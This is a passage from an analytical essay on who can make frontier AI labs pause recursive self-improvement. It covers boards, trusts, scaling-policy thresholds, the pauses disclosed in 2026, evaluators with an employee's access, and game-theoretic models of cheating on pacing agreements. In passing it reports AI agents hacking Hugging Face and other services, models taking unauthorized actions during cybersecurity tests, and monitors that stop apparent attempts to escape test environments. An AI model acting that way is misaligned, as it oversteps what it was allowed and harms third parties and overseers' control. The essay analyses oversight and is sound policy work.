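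To stop such a step, the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. If each stage takes two weeks, the trustees need four weeks, which is plenty of time when the company takes 180 days to develop a generation of AI. If a generation takes 14 days, the company would finish two more before the trustees succeeded.

The trust's majority on the board is also narrow. In early October, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Filling one of the four seats also requires an approval besides the trust's. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, since employees hold a class of shares that votes on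 certain protected matters. He expects the founders to run the company as long as their special share lasts, which is probably right in normal times. The trust would matter most if the founders and the staff disagreed, because its choice of directors could then decide the outcome.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, although it owns only 26% of the shares. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions.

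The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the commercial company's board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is not on the company's board either, but he attends its meetings as a non-voting observer. Most of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards, so on most questions the foundation's board is supervising its own members.

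The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than any charter, but OpenAI has not disclosed how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The committee may also be unable to stop a year of research, even if it can delay a release for a week.

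The committee's power to stop internal use is less certain. The memorandum explicitly lets it halt only "the release of models or AI systems". A broader clause lets the committee oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment" and gives it an effective right of approval over related actions. Internal use seems to count as either development or deployment, so the committee could reasonably claim the power to stop it. But the memorandum never mentions internal use, and OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the question. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers models in internal use, but a newer policy that the company wrote to comply with California and EU law mostly covers external models.

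This gap matters because recursive self-improvement depends on internal use. The committee also needs to know what is happening inside the company, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help with oversight.

A board with full legal power also needs enough of the staff on its side to enforce a decision. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his reinstatement, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode does not show what would happen if a board ordered a pause, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety.

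OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the three companies that have ever placed guardians of a mission above their investors, according to a Fortune (2026) report on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. One of the three arrangements failed spectacularly, and OpenAI's broke down once. This record is discouraging, but it covers only three companies.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is a division of a public company, so it has no board or shareholders of its own. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) notes that Google is among the best-known companies with two classes of voting shares. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each. They have much the same control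 over shareholder votes as Anthropic's founders, but unlike Anthropic, Alphabet has no trust that chooses some of its directors.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. The remaining check is a set of internal safety councils run by Google's own staff. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its danger level for AI research. On paper, this addresses internal use more directly than OpenAI's memorandum does. But an Alphabet executive could overrule a council without having to tell anyone outside the company.

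Alphabet can pay for a delay more easily than its rivals because it has a very profitable advertising business. But Alphabet's size also makes it harder for Hassabis to insist on a delay. If Pichai wanted a new model for Google's products, Hassabis could argue, resign or comply.

Decision-making is simpler at xAI because SpaceX owns the company and Elon Musk controls more than 80% of SpaceX's votes. He can start or stop the work without anyone's consent, so he could easily order a pause and just as easily cancel it.

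### What directors may weigh, and who can sue

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the interests of the people each company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors may therefore accept lower profits to make AI safer. The law does not set how much weight each interest should get.

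A shareholder who thought a delay too costly could sue, but would probably lose. Directors meet their balancing duty if they are well informed, have no personal conflict and make a choice that a person of sound judgement could approve. A six-week delay that cost about 1.2% of the company's value, by the rough calculation earlier, should easily meet this standard. Directors of an ordinary company such as Alphabet also have wide discretion, but they have to justify a delay as serving shareholders' long-term interests, for example by arguing that an accident would destroy the business.

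Delaware law also limits who can bring a balancing claim. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic would be $30 billion at its offering price, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is about 24,000 shares. People who own no shares cannot sue over the balance, even if the company's haste endangers them. They can sue over an injury only after it has happened. Worried citizens could in theory buy $2 million of shares and sue Anthropic for moving too fast, but the court would give the directors the same latitude that protects them when they delay.

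OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule. On safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted against a safety delay because it would cost too much would be breaking the rule. But the rule covers only safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of what counts as one. If it treated the start of automated research as a business decision, the directors could weigh profit as usual.

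Public officials can enforce OpenAI's commitments. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said that she and her Californian counterpart would sue if they had to (Delaware Public Media, 2025). No public official has made a similar agreement with Anthropic about its structure. That leaves Anthropic's trust and shareholders to defend its mission, and most of the shareholders invested to make money.

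### What each person stands to gain or lose

Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offering price. A delay that cost 1.2% of the company's value would cost each founder about $240 million on paper. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so only about $48 million of the loss would come from the shares they plan to keep. Someone who would still have about $4 billion is unlikely to risk a catastrophe for another $48 million. Founders who care about the causes they support still have a reason to want a high share price, because it lets them give more.

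The founders keep control even if they give away shares. The special share keeps its 50.1% however few ordinary shares they own, and Amodei also votes shares that two charities hold, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The founders' remaining incentives are mostly influence and reputation, which can favour either choice. A founder may want to be remembered for building the technology first or for refusing to build it carelessly. A founder may also believe that the world is safer if their own company stays ahead, so it is hard to tell whether they are acting from ambition or conscience.

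The trustees own no shares and have no claim on profits. According to Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, Anthropic pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and they often attend board meetings and advise on safety. They lose nothing from a delay, so they can judge it more impartially than anyone else involved. But they also gain little from confronting the founders. They will seldom be blamed for doing nothing, whereas if they force a change of directors and turn out to be wrong, they will have damaged a $1.5 trillion company.

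Employees have less money at stake than the founders, but a larger part of their wealth may depend on the company. Someone whose only savings are $5 million of its shares would lose $60,000 from the same delay. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, they were soon to be offered a chance to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Money was surely not their only motive, but it gave them a reason to support Altman in addition to loyalty.

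In 2026, staff pressure has also favoured restraint. Many of the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement probably own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable. Because the statement blames competition between companies, signatories don't have to accuse their own employers, but employers can also use it as an excuse. The signatories have not said they will stop work, but a manager who needs them has to consider their views. Amodei's stories about recruitment suggest that companies compete for staff partly on how responsible they seem.

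Automation will weaken employees' influence. If people do half of a company's research and half of them leave, the company loses a quarter of its research labour. If people do only 5% of the research and half of them leave, it loses 2.5%. A few specialists may remain indispensable for longer, but employees generally have more power to prevent full recursive self-improvement now than they will when it is about to begin.

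### Should a chief executive hold this power?

Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks the decision should not belong to people like Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that Amodei is also winning the race and was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan for slowing down would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei could revise any part that got in the company's way.

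Karpf is equally doubtful about evaluators who work inside the company. Government supervisors have long worked inside banks, but they have legal authority. An evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He would rather have the government write and enforce the rules.

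The self-interest Karpf describes is real, but a policy can benefit Anthropic and still be right. His argument is strongest as a point about legitimacy, because the people who would bear most of the harm have no vote in any of these companies, even one with an honest chief executive.

Supporters of leaving the choice with the developers can reply that nobody else knows enough to make it. Staff see how a model behaves in training months before the public does, and a decision that comes up every few weeks can't wait for a legislature. Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei makes the more modest claim that the risks depend heavily on the choices of "the people who build it, and the societies that govern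 it".

The case of OpenAI's agents weakens this defence, because the people who knew the systems best saw the warning signs and let the test continue. A company can also use its engineers' knowledge without giving them the final say, since they can report what they find to someone who has less to gain from continuing.

Sharing the decision could reduce mistakes considerably. Suppose seven directors each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step to be safe, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can approve the step alone, it goes ahead 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). If at least four must approve it, it goes ahead only 0.3% of the time. Requiring all seven to approve would almost eliminate the risk of allowing a dangerous step, but if each director also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe step, the board would block 52% of the safe ones.

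Directors' errors are correlated because directors mostly read the same briefing. Suppose the chief executive's staff write the briefings and miss the danger 10% of the time. If every director believes them, the board is also wrong 10% of the time, however many people vote. Adding directors or trustees then helps much less than giving the existing ones their own staff and direct access to the researchers who run the tests.

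## Can a developer commit itself to wait?

A developer can easily promise to wait, because it gains goodwill immediately and gives up nothing until the wait begins. Keeping the promise is harder, since by then the developer will probably have a powerful new model ready and a rival close behind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Someone can sincerely prefer a plan today and no longer prefer it when the time comes to carry it out.

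Under the timing rule, for example, a company with L = 0, no rivals and a cost of delay of 0.1 does best to wait 0.8 years, until the risk has fallen from 20% to 9.1%. It loses nothing by promising to do so, since it would wait anyway. Suppose a strong rival appears after three months and raises the cost of delay to 0.5. The risk is then 15.6%, so starting at once is worth 0.84 of the prize, while waiting the remaining six and a half months is worth 0.69 (e^(−0.5 × 0.54) × 0.909). The company would now lose 0.15 of the prize by keeping its promise.

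The company will keep its word only if it expects to lose more than 15% of the prize by breaking it. If outsiders detect a breach with probability q, and the company then loses F, measured as a share of the prize, this requires qF > 0.15. The loss must therefore exceed 30% of the prize if the chance of detection is 50%, and 150% if the chance is 10%.

A promise to wait is credible only if the developer would lose something by breaking it and an outsider can check whether it has. The promise must also state clearly what triggers it and what the developer will then do, because nobody can detect a breach if the developer decides for itself when the promise applies and what it requires.

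Even a sincere company has a reason not to bind itself too tightly, because it may be able to make a better decision later, when it knows more. A rule written in 2023 might stop harmless work in 2026 and miss dangerous work. Developers use this argument when they loosen their promises, and they are sometimes right.

### Thresholds for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in September 2023 with a promise to pause if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. It would be reached if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or if AI progress doubled from its average rate between 2018 and 2024, so that one year brought two years' worth. Anthropic would then have to strengthen its security or, if it could not, stop training more capable models.

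Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on February 24. It kept the doubling of progress as a threshold but changed what Anthropic commits to do when that threshold is reached. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap at that point, whatever its competitors do. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". A company can pursue a goal and miss it, so it is hard to see what would count as breaking this commitment.

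According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic gave up several earlier commitments in the same revision, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The company reasoned that blindly following such a principle would not make the world safer, given the competition. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes and was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

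Karnofsky has a point about rules written years in advance, but the revision also shows how little the original promise could bind Anthropic. The company withdrew the promise after 29 months, when competition had given it much to lose by pausing, which is when the promise would have mattered.

The new policy does contain a conditional promise to wait. TIME reported in February that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But the leaders whom the promise is supposed to restrain also judge whether those conditions hold.

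Anthropic reworded the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2. Anthropic explained that readers had noticed a doubling could refer to either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and said the clarification did not significantly change the substance. The two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of progress takes roughly ten times the research labour, and Anthropic's research staff estimated in March that AI already made them four times as productive. If the threshold had meant a doubling of productivity, the company would, by that estimate, have crossed it before the new wording came out.

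Anthropic loosened the required action but tightened the outside checking. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has detailed sections on risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and how it selects external reviewers and gives them access. An outsider is now more likely to learn that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the policy commits the company to less once it has.

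OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also became more permissive about releases when the company revised it in April 2025. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Under the revised framework, it can release a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards.

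The April 2025 version sets unusually specific thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Two signs of full automation are an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists and a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

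A halt is the clearest action in any of the current frameworks, but the speed test would trigger it late, because three months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to 15 months of 2024 progress. A timely halt therefore depends largely on the other sign, which requires judging when an agent has surpassed human scientists. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again to cover training as well as deployment.

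Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In the September 2025 version, the corresponding threshold applies once AI has been used to accelerate development well beyond historical rates. This threshold is easier to verify but is reached later, because the acceleration has to happen first. A separate threshold applies when a model could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The required action is only an internal safety review, so the company has not committed to wait for any particular length of time.

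The frameworks also make exceptions that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. These exceptions help keep a careful company from losing to a less careful rival, but they also make each company's commitment depend on the others'. Suppose that each of three companies has an independent 20% chance of dropping its safeguards, and that if one does, the other two are released from their commitments. The chance that all three keep their safeguards is then only 51% (0.8³).

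### The threshold Anthropic met

When Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it relied on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Counting expected progress lets a company act sooner. If the pace of progress doubles on January 1 and the company needs six months of results to be sure, it will have made what used to be a year's progress before it acts. If it acts on a forecast instead, it can spend those six months preparing.

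The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation, especially one the company keeps secret. Anthropic could also be more candid than it might have been under its 2024 rules, because crossing the threshold no longer threatened to stop its training. If crossing it had meant a halt, each week that Anthropic put off declaring it would have been worth a great deal of money. Anthropic could have used METR's assessment to argue honestly for waiting, since a true speed-up as low as 1.3 would not have surprised METR. A tough consequence gives a company a reason to doubt its own forecasts, so the most demanding promises have the greatest need for an outside judge.

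The declaration obliged Anthropic to pursue its roadmap goals but not to stop anything. Amodei announced the training delay and the waiting period 20 days later. In the passage on the delay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. He does not mention the threshold there. Anthropic had not promised a delay, though the forecast that led to the declaration may well have led to the delay too.

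### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If OpenAI kept this promise, one competitor would leave the race just when competition was most dangerous. Outsiders could also easily observe the promised action. The pledge's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides when it applies, by judging whether a rival shares its values, how close the rival is, and which of them is ahead.

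By some forecasts, the two-year condition already holds. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. If that counts as AGI, Anthropic may have a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. But OpenAI may too, and the pledge applies only to a project that would build AGI before OpenAI does. In a close race, when the pledge is most needed, OpenAI can always reply that it expects to win.

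Nobody has an obvious way to enforce the pledge either. To keep it, OpenAI would have to tell its investors that it was giving up the prize to help a company founded by its former employees. When OpenAI made the pledge in 2018, it was a nonprofit with no products to lose, so the pledge required almost no sacrifice.

A later statement of OpenAI's principles contains a milder version. The company expects that it will sometimes have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. That could include helping a rival, but the passage contains no condition that would trigger such help and no mention of giving up competition. OpenAI also says it must be prepared to update its positions, and promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

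### What the companies stopped in 2026

Companies' promises are easier to judge alongside what they did. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) is the main source for OpenAI's summer measures, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI) covers the September pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) covers Anthropic's summer pauses.

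| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
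| October 23 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | 11 days |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can better detect misuse |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Capabilities research with each new frontier model | 14 days after training |

Incidents caused several of the summer pauses. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face and hacked four other services (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic paused after its models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests.

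A pause after an incident is weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to wait, because the company has to repair its security anyway and the public is watching. OpenAI cut off research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each one before letting it resume. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while its product teams stopped developing new features.

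These pauses also show how little outsiders can see at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. A reader in August would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic was not. On September 1, the public learned that Anthropic had already paused some training. This and the August statement can both be true, because the pause covered only certain training environments.

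OpenAI's framework caused another delay. On August 7, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had done well enough in early tests that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

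Of all the delays in 2026, this is the best evidence that a safety framework can bind a company, because OpenAI acted on its promise before it had confirmed the danger. But the delay was short. OpenAI launched Astra a few days before September 6, less than a month after the announcement. The threshold also concerned cyberattacks, not AI research. A threshold for AI research would be harder to respect, because it would restrict the work a developer needs to keep up with its competitors.

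Sometimes a company holds back a model because it isn't good enough. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Outsiders can mistake such a delay for deliberate restraint, and the company may be happy to let them.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post raised this doubt about Anthropic's six-week delay. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a blatant trick. That may be true of a completely fake delay, but a partly fake one is harder to spot. If ordinary work would have pushed the start back by two weeks, only four of the six weeks are restraint, and perhaps nobody at the company could be certain of that. Anthropic could settle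 the question by showing an outsider the start date it had planned before it decided to delay.

OpenAI's September pause was something between a response to an incident and a policy. The company's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, describes the pause as time for safety and security work that put it at a competitive disadvantage. The eleven-day pause would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half. Anthropic gives up more by that measure, but its delay covers only pretraining, whereas OpenAI's pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models.

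OpenAI also adopted a rule for pausing work at short notice. An automated system monitors how models use tools during reinforcement learning and testing, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

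This rule has a clear trigger, a named action and a deadline, and doubt counts in favour of stopping. In the summer incident, by contrast, staff let a test continue because they weren't sure anything was wrong. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but under OpenAI's own wording, its staff take the last step. Anthropic has built a system that automatically ends any task that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, then alerts a person. That takes the decision away from people who may be tired or under pressure to finish. The same approach would be much harder to apply to a whole research programme, because there is no automatic signal that a company's progress has become too fast.

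### Anthropic's November measures

The 14-day waiting period has a clearer trigger than the threshold for AI research. A company knows when a training run ended, but it may argue for months about whether progress has doubled. The waiting period also requires a specific action, keeping the new model out of capabilities research.

The wording still leaves gaps. The rule covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which ones do. The 14 days start after training, so on a literal reading the rule does not stop the company from using an unfinished version of the model during training. Because models go through several kinds of training, the company could also argue about which one marks the end. Anthropic may not intend to use these gaps, but the rule has to hold in a close race, so it should not depend on the company's good intentions.

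The exception for safety work creates another gap. Safety researchers learn most from the newest model, so it makes sense to let them use it without waiting. But some research advances both safety and capabilities. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better researcher. If a tenth of the capabilities work could pass as safety work, a company that wanted to cheat could continue that tenth throughout the wait while technically following the rule.

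The pretraining delay, by contrast, has a minimum length but no fixed end. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wants the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment, and that Amodei would postpone the run further if necessary. A fixed wait is easy to check but ends whether or not the problem is solved. A delay that lasts until the company meets a safety standard avoids this, but the company usually judges its own success. Anthropic used such standards in the summer, when reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their old jobs. If it published the criteria for starting the next pretraining run, outsiders could judge in January whether it had met them.

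Amodei describes most of the measures as "experiments or individual actions rather than permanent commitments", and says Anthropic hopes to formalize them over time. The Straits Times reports that the waiting period could also become longer. Being open about the possibility of change is better than making a promise and later withdrawing it. But because Amodei does not present the measures as binding, Anthropic could drop the wait next month without breaking its word, so rivals and governments can't rely on it in their own plans.

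An experiment can still make a later commitment more likely. The effect of a 14-day wait on the pace of research has been estimated only in simulations, which suggest it is small. If Anthropic measured how much work its researchers lost, it could show rivals the result if the loss was small, or learn which tasks the wait delays most. To measure this, it would need to record what the teams had planned to do with each new model in those two weeks.

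Häggström objects that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one alone. Amodei has made one unconditional promise to stop, writing that Anthropic would do so if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. This would be the strongest commitment any of these companies has made if anyone could enforce it. But it takes effect only if people with strong reasons not to change their minds do so, and nobody outside can observe whether they have. By the time the evidence convinced them, it might be too late for stopping to help.

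### Evaluators with an employee's access

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Ordinary evaluators test a model that the company hands over, often shortly before its release. They can't tell from those tests when the company first used the model to build the next one, or whether it moved computing power back to capabilities research. An embedded evaluator could find out from internal messages, experiment logs and staff. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and the company has begun working with such evaluators.

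Checking the 14-day wait would be fairly simple, since a company's computers can record which model did which job. Suppose Anthropic secretly used the new model for 2% of its capabilities jobs. An evaluator who read 100 randomly chosen capabilities jobs would have an 87% chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the share were 0.2%, the chance would fall to 18%, but a breach that small would hardly speed up research. The evaluator would find it harder to judge whether a job that Anthropic labelled as safety research really was safety research.

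METR's November review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what inside access can achieve. METR found that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was still below 2x was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the private estimate was to the company's own threshold. Only someone who could compare the public and private versions could have pointed this out.

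The correction came nearly three months after the report. A company with a generation time of 14 days could go through about six generations in that time. At that speed, evaluators would have to work continuously and report within days. METR will also take part in an independent review of Anthropic's summer incidents, which will be useful for learning from them but also comes after the fact.

An evaluator's findings deter a breach only if they reach someone who can act on them. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to redact METR's assessment if it was protecting research methods, but a company could use the same right of redaction to hide a broken promise. It seems straightforward to solve this by having the company give the evaluator, before the wait begins, an irrevocable right to publish one sentence stating whether the company kept the rule. Rivals would learn nothing from that sentence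 about how to train a model, so a company that refused to allow it would need to explain why.

### What a broken promise costs

The legal penalty for breaking a promise is small. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework. A six-week delay might cost Anthropic $19 billion by the rough calculation earlier, which is 19,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. A developer can also revise its framework before it acts, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine applies only to promises in the framework, so it would not cover the 14-day wait unless Anthropic added it.

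Anthropic's share sale might also discourage it from breaking a commitment to wait. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, so a company would take a legal risk if it told them it was waiting when it wasn't. But this deters lying more than it deters ending the wait early, because a company that openly announced it was no longer waiting would be safe from such a suit, and its shares might rise.

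A requirement to give notice could do more than a fine of this size. If the company in the opening example had to announce 60 days before starting that it would no longer wait, the gain from breaking its promise would fall from 0.15 to about 0.10 of the prize, because part of the wait would be over by then. Staff, customers and governments would also have two months to object. Anthropic and OpenAI usually explain revisions when they publish them, so people can complain but seldom have time to prevent the change.

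For now, a company's main reason to keep these promises is its reputation. A company known for keeping its word recruits more easily, and regulators may trust it more. Suppose this reputation is worth 2 units a month, while breaking the promise would bring in 10 units at once and destroy the reputation. The company will keep the promise as long as it expects the reputation to matter for more than five months. If it expects an intelligence explosion to end ordinary competition in three months, the reputation is worth only 6 units, so the company will break the promise.

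In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, the user Afterimage doubted that Amodei would fake a pause unless superintelligence was less than a few months away, since breaking his word now would lose trust for a minor gain. If that is right, the delays of 2026 are good evidence that Anthropic will keep modest promises while the stakes are modest, but much weaker evidence about the final months before full recursive self-improvement. A promise to wait would matter most in those months, but Anthropic would have the least to gain from a good reputation.

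OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki evidently doubts that voluntary promises will be enough. In a September essay, he argued that slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce commitments that are now voluntary. But the essay doesn't give a numerical trigger for a pause, a duration or a negotiated means of enforcement, as Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI points out.

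## Can rivals and governments set a common pace?

Developers lose less by waiting when their rivals wait too. Under the timing rule, a company with L = 0 starts at once if it faces a strong rival, but prefers to wait 0.8 years if a shared rule makes the rival wait just as long. A company that refuses to wait alone may therefore support a law or an agreement that makes everyone wait.

### What cheating does to an agreement

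Suppose two equally matched companies each choose between starting full recursive self-improvement now and waiting a year. As before, the risk of disaster is 20% now and 7.4% after a year, and the cost of delay is 0.1. The prize is worth 100. A company that starts alone wins it unless there is a disaster, and if both start together, each has an even chance of winning. Each company loses 100 in a disaster, whoever causes it. The table shows one company's expected payoff.

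| The company's choice | Rival waits | Rival starts now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 35 | −20 |
| Start now | 60 | 20 |

If both companies start now, each gets 20 (half of 80, minus 20). If both wait, each gets 35, so an agreement to wait is worth 15 to each of them. But a company gets more by starting, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, the company gets 60 by starting and 35 by waiting. If the rival starts, it gets 20 by starting and −20 by waiting. A company that promises to wait and then secretly starts therefore gains 25 if its rival waits.

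Inspection can remove that gain. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating company with probability q, early enough for its rival to start as well, so that both end up with 20. Cheating is then worth 60 − 40q on average, which is less than the 35 from complying only if q is above 62.5%. If a company that is caught also pays a penalty of 40, cheating is worth 60 − 80q, and q only has to be above 31.25%.

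A company also has to trust its rival, because it gets −20 if it waits while the rival cheats undetected. The next table leaves out the penalty and shows how likely the rival must be to behave honestly for waiting to remain the better choice.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Value of cheating an honest rival | Trust needed to keep waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | No amount is enough |
| 70% | 32 | 80% |
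| 80% | 28 | 53% |
| 90% | 24 | 27% |

Two companies that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if there is a 90% chance of detecting cheating, but at 70% they must already be fairly confident in each other. The payoffs behind these results are invented, but catching a cheat in time would matter with other payoffs too, because a rival that learns of a breach too late can't respond to it.

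### Proposals for a shared pace

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing a speed of progress and adjusting it, whereas a pause stops progress and then resumes it, perhaps in a worse position. Leicht expects governments to try pacing before long, and fears they will choose a flawed mechanism if nobody has prepared a better one.

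In the Anthropic Institute's June offer, Anthropic "expects" that it would join a slowdown or temporary pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. A pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Given the payoffs above, it makes sense to insist on verification. Without inspection, starting is the better choice whatever the rival does, and waiting becomes better only if inspectors are likely to catch cheating in time. But the offer commits Anthropic to little for now, because the verification systems it depends on do not exist. Anthropic has promised to research them, so its progress on that research is a fair test of how serious it is about the offer.

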